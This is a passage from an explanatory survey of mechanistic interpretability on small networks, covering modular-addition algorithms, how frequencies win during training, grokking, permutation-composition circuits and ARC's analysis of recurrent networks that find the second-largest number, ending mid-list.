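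In the same year, Andrey Gromov wrote down explicit weights for a two-layer network whose neurons square their input and each use a single frequency. Yip and colleagues argue that he gave too little evidence that trained networks follow this formula, because he showed only that their weights are roughly single waves. Work by He and colleagues answered part of this objection by measuring the phases and changing the activation function.

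### The clock and the pizza

Networks can place numbers on the same circles and still combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight.

The first transformer used the method that Nanda's group had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It adds the two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, and the correct answer's score does not depend on how far apart the inputs are.

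The second used what they call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two inputs on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle ω(x + y)/2. Each possible sum has its own line, so the lines divide the disc into slices, and the slice that contains the midpoint identifies the answer. The score is

|cos(ω(x − y)/2)|·cos(ω(x + y − j))

This method doesn't need to multiply the inputs. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, it can double the angle using only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. The drawback is that the midpoint of any two opposite inputs is the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10.

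To distinguish the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues compared how each network responded to a small change in either embedding. A network that uses only the midpoint should respond in the same way to both changes. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the pizza network scored 99% and the clock network 33%. They then reduced the pizza network's embeddings to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, the network was only 32.8% accurate and failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts, but with all six circles it was 100% accurate.

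They also trained many transformers with attention set between the two extremes. Networks with more attention tended to learn the clock, while those with wider layers tended to learn the pizza, and some appeared to mix the two. A small change in architecture can therefore change the algorithm, but these two algorithms do not account for every network. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged their embeddings in clean circles, and the share was lower for deeper ones.

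He's two-layer network counts as an example of the pizza algorithm because it adds the two inputs before applying the activation function. The algorithm's weakness partly remains after all the frequencies are added together, and it appears as false peaks at 2x and 2y.

### How later work revises the contrast

Yip and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons double the angle in a pizza network. In a transformer with constant attention, they found the same relationship that He's group later studied, with output phases twice the input phases and nearly even spacing. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

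∫ ReLU(cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ))·cos(ωj + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(ω(x + y − j))

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, about as wide as the gap between neighbouring phases. The sum gets closer to the integral as the gaps narrow, so the group could bound the error from the weights without running the network on every pair of inputs. This is stronger support than a good fit to the neurons' outputs, because it shows from the weights what the ReLU layer computes. The pattern also held in 150 other transformers.

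They also explained why the scores of supposed pizza networks look more like clock scores than they should. They argued that these networks also use a second circle at twice each main frequency, which helps when the inputs are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had seen such circles but thought they mattered little in the finished network.

Let d = ω(x − y) be the angle between the inputs. On the second circle, the midpoint points in the direction ω(x + y), with a length factor of cos d. If the network subtracts half of this from the pizza's contribution, the combined factor is |cos(d/2)| − ½·cos d, which stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair of inputs, whereas the pizza's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. With this correction, the scores of a network that works with midpoints would depend only weakly on the distance between the inputs, much like a clock's.

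*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and plain two-layer networks all follow one general method. It compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several smaller remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number in that range belongs to both cosets.

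In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to numbers 6 apart, so it detects exact cosets. Since 67 is prime, there are no such cosets modulo 67, but a neuron with frequency 11 still responds almost identically to numbers 6 apart. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers that activate such a neuron an approximate coset. In their account, each neuron detects whether the answer is in one approximate coset, and the sum over many neurons identifies the answer that is in all the detected ones.

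McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and replaced each first-layer neuron with a pure cosine, usually without losing accuracy. This is good evidence that cosine neurons are common, but less direct evidence for the comparison with remainders. Their theorem shows that any first-layer ReLU neuron with this cosine form is active only on an approximate coset, so the account largely follows from the cosines. A more specific finding is that networks adding modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies with exact cosets. They treat clock and pizza as two ways of carrying out the same general method, so the differences between the two remain.

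Their experiments also identify what separates networks with all frequencies from those with only a few. A network with one hidden layer that reads the numbers as separate symbols learns all of them. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer cuts this to a handful, which grows roughly with the logarithm of p. They proved that a few frequencies can be enough. If a network gives m randomly chosen frequencies equal weight, the correct answer leads all others by more than δ·m with probability at least ρ, provided that

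m > (2·ln p − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. This explains why five frequencies can work in Nanda's network. It does not explain why adding an embedding leads training to use so few, a question McCracken and colleagues leave open.

### Networks that compose permutations

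The numbers modulo a prime form a group under addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, and each element has an inverse that undoes its effect. The permutations of a deck of cards also form a group, where the operation is to carry out one rearrangement after another. Researchers have trained similar networks to combine two permutations, but they have disagreed about how the networks do it.

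Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices. Each permutation can be represented by a matrix, so that the product of two matrices represents carrying out one permutation after the other. For example, the six permutations of three cards correspond to the six ways of rotating or flipping an equilateral triangle onto itself, each of which has a 2 × 2 matrix. In their account, a network converts its inputs to matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the method reduces to the clock algorithm.

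In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under the same conditions and inferred a different algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues' summary, the networks use circuits built on cosets. One coset contains every permutation that moves the first card to the third position. If the first permutation moves a card from position 1 to position 3, and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, then the combined permutation moves that card from 1 to 5. A circuit can compute this without computing where the other cards go, and enough facts of this kind determine the full answer.

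The two readings are hard to tell apart because they share much of their mathematics. We can write a permutation as a table of zeros and ones, where each entry shows whether a particular card moves to a particular position. This table is one of the matrices that the first reading could use, and each entry also shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. The same neuron can therefore look like part of a matrix or like a coset detector. To choose between the readings, we need to know what the network does with these values, which a close fit between activations and a formula does not establish.

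Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested the readings by trying to turn them into proofs of accuracy. Running a network on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but requires no understanding of the network. For the 120 permutations of five cards, this means checking 14,400 pairs. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it identifies which features of the weights matter and limits the error from everything else. Yip and colleagues used the same standard for their integral, and ARC has a similar aim with its mechanistic estimates.

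Neither of the earlier readings alone gave Wu's group a useful guarantee. They then found further structure in the weights and combined it with parts of both readings into a fuller explanation, which gave strong guarantees for many of their networks but not all. The earlier readings may still be accurate, since an accurate but incomplete description can also leave too much of the error unexplained.

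## Why each neuron in the modular-addition network settles on one frequency

Before training, a neuron in the network that adds modulo 23 has random weights, and their Fourier transform contains all 11 frequencies. After training, only one is left, and different neurons keep different ones. The formula for the finished network doesn't explain how the other ten disappeared. Several groups have derived an explanation from the equations of training, mostly for neurons that square their input. They describe each neuron as increasing an average margin, a utility or an energy, which are nearly the same quantity for this task.

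### What a neuron gains from a single frequency

He et al. write a neuron's starting weights as a sum of waves. At each frequency, the input weights contain α·cos(ωj + φ) and the output weights contain β·cos(ωj + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ start out random. In a trained neuron, ψ is twice φ, so they track the mismatch D = 2φ − ψ, which shrinks to zero during training.

While all weights are tiny, the network gives every answer almost the same probability. Lowering the usual classification loss then amounts to raising the average margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the mean score of all answers, averaged over all pairs of inputs. For one squaring neuron, this works out as

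average margin = ½·(α₁²·β₁·cos D₁ + α₂²·β₂·cos D₂ + …)

with one term per frequency. Each term is largest when D is zero, which accounts for the doubled phase.

The formula also favours a single frequency, because each term multiplies three heights together. Suppose a neuron's weights have a fixed total length and every mismatch is zero. Dividing the squared length equally between two frequencies gives 71% of the margin the neuron would have with one, and dividing it equally among all 11 gives 30%.

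### The race inside a neuron

Gradient flow climbs this margin. With time measured in units of 1/p, the equations for each frequency are

dα/dt = 2·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt = α²·cos D

dD/dt = −(4·β + α²/β)·sin D

(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation gives a plus.) The heights grow at a speed proportional to cos D, and the phases rotate into alignment at a speed proportional to sin D. Better alignment speeds up growth, and larger heights speed up both alignment and growth. A frequency with a mismatch above 90° shrinks at first, because cos D is negative, and grows once the mismatch falls below 90°.

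None of these equations contains the heights or phases of another frequency. The frequencies compete only in the sense that one outgrows the rest. Suppose two frequencies start with the same heights, A with a mismatch of 20° and B with 80°. Solving the equations gives the following, with output heights as multiples of their starting value and time scaled to match:

| Time | Height of A | Mismatch of A | Height of B | Mismatch of B |
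|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20° | 1 | 80° |
| 0.37 | 2 | 1.4° | 1.5 | 10° |
| 0.58 | 10 | 0.01° | 3.5 | 0.7° |
| 0.62 | 100 | under 0.01° | 5.1 | 0.2° |

Both frequencies line up their phases early, so the difference between them comes from the lead A gained while B's phase was still turning. Growth then accelerates so sharply that A goes from 10 to 100 in a small fraction of the time it took to double.

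He and colleagues proved that, if all frequencies start with equal heights and random phases, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate the neuron, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. Its lead can take a while to appear. With 11 random mismatches, the smallest two are on average 15° and 30°. When the first of these frequencies has grown 100-fold, the second has grown 35-fold, and when the first has grown 1,000-fold, the second has grown about 52-fold. The starting weights must therefore be very small for one frequency to dominate clearly, because the equations hold only while the network's outputs are negligible.

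In a real network the starting heights differ too, and the theorem does not cover this. The equations suggest that height matters a great deal. If both heights of a frequency start twice as large, it goes through the same stages in half the time. Despite its mismatch of 80°, B would need to start only 15% higher to catch A. In the group's simulations, which varied both height and mismatch, frequencies also grew most when they started with large heights and small mismatches.

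The same independence helps explain why the finished layer covers every frequency and why its phases are evenly spread. If each of 512 neurons settles on one of 11 equally likely frequencies, the chance that any frequency gets no neurons is negligible. He et al. proved that if the starting phases are uniformly random, the final phases of a very large number of neurons are also uniform. The even spread that cancels the unwanted waves can therefore come directly from the random initial weights.

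### Two meanings of "lottery ticket"

He and colleagues call this race a lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's starting heights and mismatch determine its chances of winning. The name comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), in which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could be trained alone to perform the task about as well as the full network. They looked for such subnetworks by training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the rest to their initial values and training again. Subnetworks restarted from new random values did worse, so the original values mattered.

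In modular addition, frequencies compete within each neuron, and one wins. Every neuron can remain in the network, and almost all of its weights stay nonzero. Deleting individual weights would damage the winning frequency's wave along with the losing ones. He's mechanism therefore produces sparsity in frequencies, not the sparsity in weights that the 2019 hypothesis describes.

The evidence also differs, because Frankle and Carbin retrained the subnetworks they had selected, while He's group derived the winning frequency from equations. He's group came closest to retraining a ticket when they started each squaring neuron with a single frequency. The neurons kept that frequency throughout training, which is consistent with another of the group's theorems, though that theorem covers only the early stage. But the group chose these frequencies at random, so the experiment does not test whether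 the frequency that wins from a mixed start would also have learned the task alone.

### Learning the strongest frequency first

In He's experiments, the network receives each number as a separate symbol, called a one-hot input. Kunin and colleagues applied their theory, in which neurons activate one at a time or in groups, to other encodings as well. They represent 0 by any list of p values and each other number a by the same list shifted a places. A list with a single 1 and otherwise zeros gives one-hot inputs, while other lists contain some frequencies more strongly than others. Their network squares its input, has separate input weights for the two numbers, and learns to output the list that represents the sum.

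The group proved that a dormant neuron of fixed length has the highest utility when both sets of input weights and the output weights are cosine waves at the strongest frequency in the encoding. The two input phases must add up to the output phase, apart from a shift due to the encoding. If the inputs are one-hot and the two sets of input weights are equal, the output phase is again twice the input phase.

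Once enough neurons have fitted that frequency, it disappears from the residual, and the remaining dormant neurons gain most from fitting the next strongest. The network therefore learns frequencies in order of strength. The estimated wait for each is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait eight times as long. In one simulation with p = 20, the encoding contained three frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, 0.31 and 0 as the network learns each frequency. Eighteen neurons learned the three frequencies in the predicted order.

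That is six neurons per frequency, which is enough to reach the lowest loss possible with that frequency. The construction is simple. Let u and v be the waves that a neuron reads from the first and second number. A second neuron can have the same weights, except that v and the output weights change sign. Together they compute

(u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4·u·v

This removes the separate squares of u and v, which cause the false peaks at 2x and 2y in He's network. The product still contains unwanted waves that depend on the phases, and three such pairs with evenly spaced input phases cancel them. He's network can't remove the false peaks this way because its neurons use the same input weights for both numbers.

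According to the theorem about the best direction, a neuron's utility also has no other local maxima. I think this is too strong when a neuron starts close to a weaker frequency. Suppose the strengths are 10 and 5, and a neuron lies entirely at the weaker frequency with utility 1. The same neuron at the stronger frequency would have utility 8. Moving 1% of its squared length there lowers its utility to 0.99^1.5 + 8·0.01^1.5, or 0.993. Moving further raises the utility only once the neuron has more than about 1.5% of its squared length at the stronger frequency. Weaker frequencies are therefore lower local maxima, and a neuron that starts near one can settle there.

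The input encoding determines the heights of the utility's peaks. With one-hot inputs the peaks are all equally high, because a list with a single 1 contains every frequency at strength 1, apart from the constant part, which the theory removes. Kunin's theorem then gives no order in which the network should learn the frequencies, and a neuron's initial weights determine which peak it reaches. He's equations describe how this happens. With shared input weights, the utility is the same sum of α²·β·cos D in both theories, so they describe the same climb.

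This might also help explain why networks with a trainable embedding use only a few frequencies, a question that McCracken and colleagues left open. All neurons share the embedding, so a frequency that training made slightly stronger there would become more useful to every neuron, which could strengthen it further. This explanation is a conjecture, because Kunin's proof assumes a fixed encoding.

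### Margin and energy

In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023), Morwani and colleagues asked which weights give the largest margin when their total size is limited. According to He and colleagues, Morwani's group measured this size with the ℓ2,3 norm, an unusual penalty that cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector and adds the results.

Doubling all of a squaring neuron's weights multiplies both its contribution to the margin and its contribution to the sum of cubes by eight, so the penalty does not favour one large neuron over several smaller ones, or the reverse. An ordinary sum of squares would favour one large neuron, because splitting its squared length equally between two neurons would reduce the average margin to 71% of its original value. For ReLU neurons, whose outputs grow with the square of their length, ordinary weight decay is neutral.

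Like the minimal-norm theorems, this argument describes the best network, not necessarily the one that training finds. He's calculation partly addresses this by showing that training starts by raising the average margin. But a network with a high average margin can still get some pairs wrong, so it also needs enough frequencies and suitable phases to answer every pair correctly.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, gives a theory that also covers memorisation and divides training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training examples using the hidden layer's nearly random activity. Then each hidden neuron learns on its own. Finally, the neurons affect each other through what the network has yet to learn.

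In the second stage, each neuron's input weights change to increase an energy function that depends only on those weights. To calculate the energy, we add up the neuron's outputs separately for each possible answer, over all the training pairs with that answer. We then subtract the average of these totals from each one, square the differences, add them up and halve the result. The energy is high if the neuron's output depends on the answer. A linear neuron has zero energy when training covers every pair, because each number then appears equally often with every answer. The network therefore needs a nonlinear activation to learn anything useful.

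A neuron's largest possible total margin, with output weights of length 1, is the square root of twice its energy. Tian proved that for squaring neurons and an odd modulus, the neuron uses a single frequency at every local maximum of the energy, and all these maxima are equally high. This supports the tie between single frequencies. An even modulus adds a frequency whose weights alternate in sign and whose energy is twice as high.

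In the third stage, the learned frequencies drop out of the energy function, so its remaining local maxima are at the frequencies no neuron has learned yet. Neurons with similar activity also push each other apart. Both effects matter most in a narrow layer. If each neuron picked one of 11 frequencies at random, covering them all would take 33 neurons on average, and sometimes many more. A layer of 512 neurons would almost certainly cover them all by chance.

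Tian also proved that the single-frequency maxima remain when training uses only a random subset of the pairs, if the subset contains at least on the order of M·ln M pairs, where M is the modulus. The network therefore needs a smaller fraction of all M² pairs as M grows. Experiments with different moduli closely matched this prediction. Near the threshold, the cosine solutions can coexist with memorising ones that have higher energy, so reaching the highest maximum can be a disadvantage. For M = 127 and 20% of the pairs, Adam found cosine waves with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but with 0.005 it found a solution that did not generalise.

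### Grokking in three stages

For their grokking experiment, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 75% of the 529 pairs for addition modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2.0. They measured how concentrated each neuron's weights were in frequency with the inverse participation ratio:

ratio = (sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients) / (sum of their squares)²

The score is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and 1/23 if all 23 are equally large. Because each frequency has a sine and a cosine coefficient, a perfect single-frequency neuron scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on its phase. The researchers also tracked the average length of the neurons' weight vectors.

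The network memorised its training set in two stages. By about step 1,000, it had learned the pairs that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, but its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order had fallen to zero. By about step 2,200, it had learned those as well.

Test accuracy was then around 70%, but the network had not yet really generalised. It adds its two inputs before applying ReLU, so it gives the same answer for them in either order. About 72% of the held-out pairs should appear in the training set with the inputs swapped, which accounts for almost all of the accuracy. The network failed completely on pairs that were missing from the training set in both orders.

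During memorisation, the weights grew rapidly and the leading frequency's phases roughly aligned. Each neuron already had one dominant frequency and smaller amounts of others. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution, and think the extra frequencies come from fitting an incomplete set of pairs. At this point the loss had much more influence than weight decay.

Between memorisation and about step 10,000, the weights kept growing overall, while weight decay removed most of the extra frequencies and the test loss fell sharply. This timing is plausible if the run used the step size of 0.0001 from the group's other experiments. Weight decay would then shrink each weight by 0.02% per step, and a frequency that no longer had a gradient would fall to about a fifth of its amplitude between steps 2,200 and 10,000. The dominant frequency would keep growing because its gradient would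 still be increasing it.

After about step 10,000, the training loss was so close to zero that weight decay became the main influence on the weights. Their average length began to fall, and the remaining traces of other frequencies slowly disappeared. Test accuracy, already close to 100%, rose slowly to 100%.

In this account, weight decay cleans up a solution that already contains the right frequencies, but Tian gives it an earlier role. Once the output layer has fitted the training set, the gradient reaching the hidden layer is roughly proportional to weight decay, at least when weight decay is small, so without it the hidden neurons stop learning. In Tian's experiments, averaged over 15 runs, networks with 2,048 neurons trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 71 grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

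This comparison shows that weight decay made the difference in that setting, but it may not be necessary in others. Tian confirmed an earlier report by Gromov that a large initial learning rate can produce grokking without any weight penalty, possibly because with a large rate the hidden layer learns enough before the output layer has fitted the data.

The two accounts also differ on how much the hidden layer learns during memorisation. In Tian's first stage, the hidden layer's weights barely change, but in He's run a leading frequency had already emerged by step 2,200. The runs differ in modulus, width and weight decay, so both descriptions could be right in their own settings. One could test what weight decay does in He's network by switching it off at step 2,200 and checking whether the extra frequencies remain.

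### Where the proofs stop short of the experiments

The four theories agree that single frequencies are the natural end point for a squaring neuron, but they start from different assumptions:

| Theory | Loss or objective | Weight penalty | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Classification loss | None | Tiny, with equal heights at all frequencies |
| Kunin and colleagues | Squared error | None | Tiny and random |
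| Morwani and colleagues | Margin | Sum of cubed neuron lengths | Not needed, since the theory describes the best network |
| Tian | Squared error | Weight decay, with input weights kept at length 1 | Random hidden weights and small output weights |

Kunin's proof also assumes that all the neurons for one frequency activate together. In their main experiments, by contrast, He and colleagues start with PyTorch's default initial weights and normalise them. These weights have unequal magnitudes and may not be small enough for the frequencies to grow independently until one clearly dominates.

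The theorems about single frequencies, except Tian's result for random subsets, assume training on every pair. That assumption keeps the frequencies separate in He's equations, because when the product of two different waves is summed over all the pairs with a given answer, the positive and negative terms cancel. If a quarter of the pairs are missing, the cancellation is incomplete, and one frequency can affect the growth of another. So the equations do not strictly apply to the grokking run, although the same kind of race between frequencies seems to occur there.

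The largest gap in this explanation is ReLU. The equations lead us to expect squaring networks to be unstable, with a few well-aligned neurons outgrowing the rest, because the acceleration that separates frequencies within a neuron also separates neurons from each other. A ReLU neuron's output grows with the square of its length, rather than the cube as in a squaring network, so a neuron that starts out longer has less of an advantage.

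The ReLU analysis starts with a neuron that already has a single frequency and a matching phase. At that frequency, the gradient strengthens the existing wave without rotating it. The gradient also pushes the neuron towards multiples of the frequency, and these pushes weaken roughly with the square of the multiple. The formulas in the proof imply that the push on the input weights at three times the neuron's frequency is still 60% as strong as the push at the frequency itself, although only small values appeared at the multiples in the experiment. The proof shows that a ReLU neuron's main frequency is reinforced once it dominates, but no theorem here shows how that frequency comes to dominate from a random mixture.

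## How recurrent networks find the second-largest number in a list

The networks that add modulo a prime are fairly easy to read because they repeat one small formula across hundreds of neurons. Some networks with far fewer weights have been harder to read. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a set of networks that have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less understands the network with 32 weights, but not the one with 432.

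### Two neurons and two numbers

A recurrent network reads a list one number at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. The hidden state h contains one value per neuron and starts at zero. When the network reads a number x, it updates the state:

new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, which connect every neuron to every neuron, and u holds one input weight per neuron. The network uses the same W and u at every step and has no biases. After the last number, it computes a score for each position, V·h, where V holds the output weights, and outputs the position with the highest score. With d neurons and n numbers, the network has d + d² + n·d weights, or 10 for two neurons and two numbers.

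ARC built a network of this size by hand. When it reads x, its two neurons take the values

- first neuron: ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)
- second neuron: ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)

At the end, position 0 scores h₁ − h₂ and position 1 scores h₂ − h₁.

For the list (3, 5), the first number sets the neurons to ReLU(3) and ReLU(−3), so the hidden state is (3, 0). The second sets them to ReLU(5 − 3) and ReLU(−5 + 3), so the state becomes (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network outputs position 0, where the 3 is.

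The network is provably always right. After the first number, h₁ − h₂ = ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀) = x₀. The second step therefore gives ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so position 0 scores x₁ − x₀, and the network picks it exactly when x₁ is larger. The network needs the second neuron because a single ReLU neuron would output zero for any negative number and lose its value.

### Ten trained weights

The trained network of this size is wrong on about one list in 13,000, when both numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To find out why, ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights became +1 and −1, which doesn't change what the network computes. The other weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built network, but different sizes:

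- first neuron: ReLU(x − p·h₁ + q·h₂)
- second neuron: ReLU(−x + r·h₁ − s·h₂)

Here p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. The network's choice depends only on the score of position 1 minus the score of position 0. This difference is B·h₂ − A·h₁, where A and B are positive and come from the output weights.

Because ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the difference is a linear function of x₀ and x₁ as long as the same neurons stay active. ARC divided the plane of all possible lists into six such regions, three with x₀ positive and three with x₀ negative. Working through the update rule for positive x₀ gives:

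| Second number | Active neurons | Score of position 1 minus score of position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Below p·x₀ | Second | B·(r·x₀ − x₁) |
| Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | Both | (A·p + B·r)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ |
| Above r·x₀ | First | A·(p·x₀ − x₁) |

In the top row, x₁ is the smaller number and the difference is positive, so the network correctly chooses position 1. In the bottom row, x₁ is the larger number and the difference is negative, so the network correctly chooses position 0. Neither result depends on the exact weights. The middle region contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The network is always right in this region only if the two coefficients, A·p + B·r and A + B, are equal. The regions with negative x₀ work the same way, with q and s in place of r and p.

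In the trained network, the coefficients in the two middle regions agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted away from x₀ = x₁ by about 0.014 degrees on each side of the origin. Normally distributed lists are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is 0.028/360, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured.

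Many other sets of weights would make the coefficients exactly equal. For example, the network is always right with p = s = 0.5, q = r = 1.5 and A = B, although its recurrent weights differ from those of the hand-built version. ARC's analysis explains why the trained weights work, but not why training reached them instead of another set from this family.

### Estimates that do not rely on samples

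The calculation of the error rate is a mechanistic estimate that takes a handful of arithmetic operations. Sampling, which means counting the network's mistakes on random lists, would need tens of thousands of lists to come within 1 part in 13,000.

A mechanistic estimate can also be very crude. For a network that chooses between ten positions, someone who has not looked at the weights might estimate an accuracy of 10%. ARC therefore judges an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computation, and compares it with sampling. If a network has accuracy q, the expected squared error from testing it on N random lists is q·(1 − q)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3%, ten thousand lists give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, so it is hard for a mechanistic estimate to be more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

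A mechanistic estimator can also run the network on some inputs, but it differs from a sampler in how it treats the inputs it hasn't checked. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a function of n bits for which a rough argument suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to treat the other inputs like those 100. Its estimate can rise only if it is given such a reason.

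ARC mainly wants to use this approach to estimate the probabilities of events that are too rare to sample, although it seems perverse when samples are easy to get. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find the failure rate. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately from about three million inputs and multiply them.

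ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the method should produce an estimate whose squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output. The explanation may be as long as the network's list of weights, up to a constant factor. Because an explanation that long could contain the answer, ARC requires the estimates to be good on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

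### Counting surprise

Squared error measures how useful an explanation is for prediction. To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses a second measure, surprise accounting, which it set out in 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The unit is the bit. A fact that had a 50% chance of being true counts as one bit, and a fact that had a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11. The first term is the total for all the facts that had to happen to be true for the explanation to hold.

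The group illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this takes one bit and lowers the remaining surprise to 106.25 bits, so the total is 107.25. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes 22 more bits, one for each matching pair of gates or wires. Since a statement or its negation is always true, nothing remains to explain, and the total falls to 23 bits.

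For the ten-weight network, ARC's tally is:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the neurons adds no bits, since it would work for any weights. The remaining surprise is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact. The third row may be unnecessary because in the outer regions one coefficient is p, q, r or s times the other, so the second row already determines which is larger. In that case, 36 bits would be enough.

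ARC calls an explanation a full understanding when its total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If training had to find weights that only one random network in 2⁴⁰ would match, an explanation with 40 bits of surprise accounts for all of that selection. An explanation with far more surprise would count something as a coincidence when training had produced it for a reason. ARC judges, without having measured the selection in the training run, that 40 bits is a plausible match here, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions nearly equal.

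There are good reasons to accept a weaker standard of explanation. Most interpretability researchers aim for a partial understanding that a person can use, for instance to predict what an ablation will do. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's explanations as objects in a formal language, which an algorithm turns into estimates. These objects may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. The bit count also depends on the alternatives considered. Noticing an OR gate takes one bit only if the gate could otherwise have been an AND, and there is no agreed list of alternatives for a trained weight.

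In another respect, the standard is looser than a proof. The proofs of accuracy for networks that combine permutations had to bound every error in the worst case. ARC instead assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, much as most people would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. The estimate can be revised if someone finds more structure. For a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds did.

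### Four neurons and three numbers

The next network in the same family has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC could in principle check its linear regions one by one, as before, but each region requires computation and adds bits of surprise, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For long lists, the checks would add more bits than the weights take up, and the size of the weights is already an upper limit on how much selection training can have done.

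Reversing the sign of both numbers and swapping the two neurons leaves the update rule of the hand-built two-neuron network unchanged. The three regions with negative x₀ are therefore copies of the three with positive x₀ and need no separate check. The three-number task has a similar symmetry, because the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one and stays in the middle when all the signs change.

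In the trained 32-weight network, the symmetries are only approximate. Treating two regions as copies reduces computation and surprise but introduces an error. ARC's Jacob Hilton worked out two estimates of the network's accuracy that exploit different approximate symmetries and need different amounts of computation. The estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that is 99.99% accurate.

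### A running maximum

The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers one at a time, and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. Each neuron is either on or off at each of the ten steps, and these 160 on/off states divide the possible inputs into too many regions to check individually. ARC instead looked for groups of neurons that depend on few others.

Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

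- neuron 2: ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
- neuron 4: ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

where n₂ and n₄ are their values before the step. Together they keep a running maximum, the largest number so far (or zero, if every number so far is negative).

The sum n₂ + n₄ tracks the running maximum because ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Suppose the sum equals the running maximum M before the network reads x. Neuron 2 then takes the value M, and neuron 4 takes the value ReLU(x − M) = max(x, M) − M, the amount by which x raises the maximum. Their new sum is max(x, M), the updated maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so the sum is correct at the start and after every step.

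Splitting the maximum between two neurons is useful because neuron 2 alone always holds the maximum from one step earlier, which excludes the most recent number.

### Maxima that leave one number out

Three more neurons build on this pair:

- neuron 7: ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
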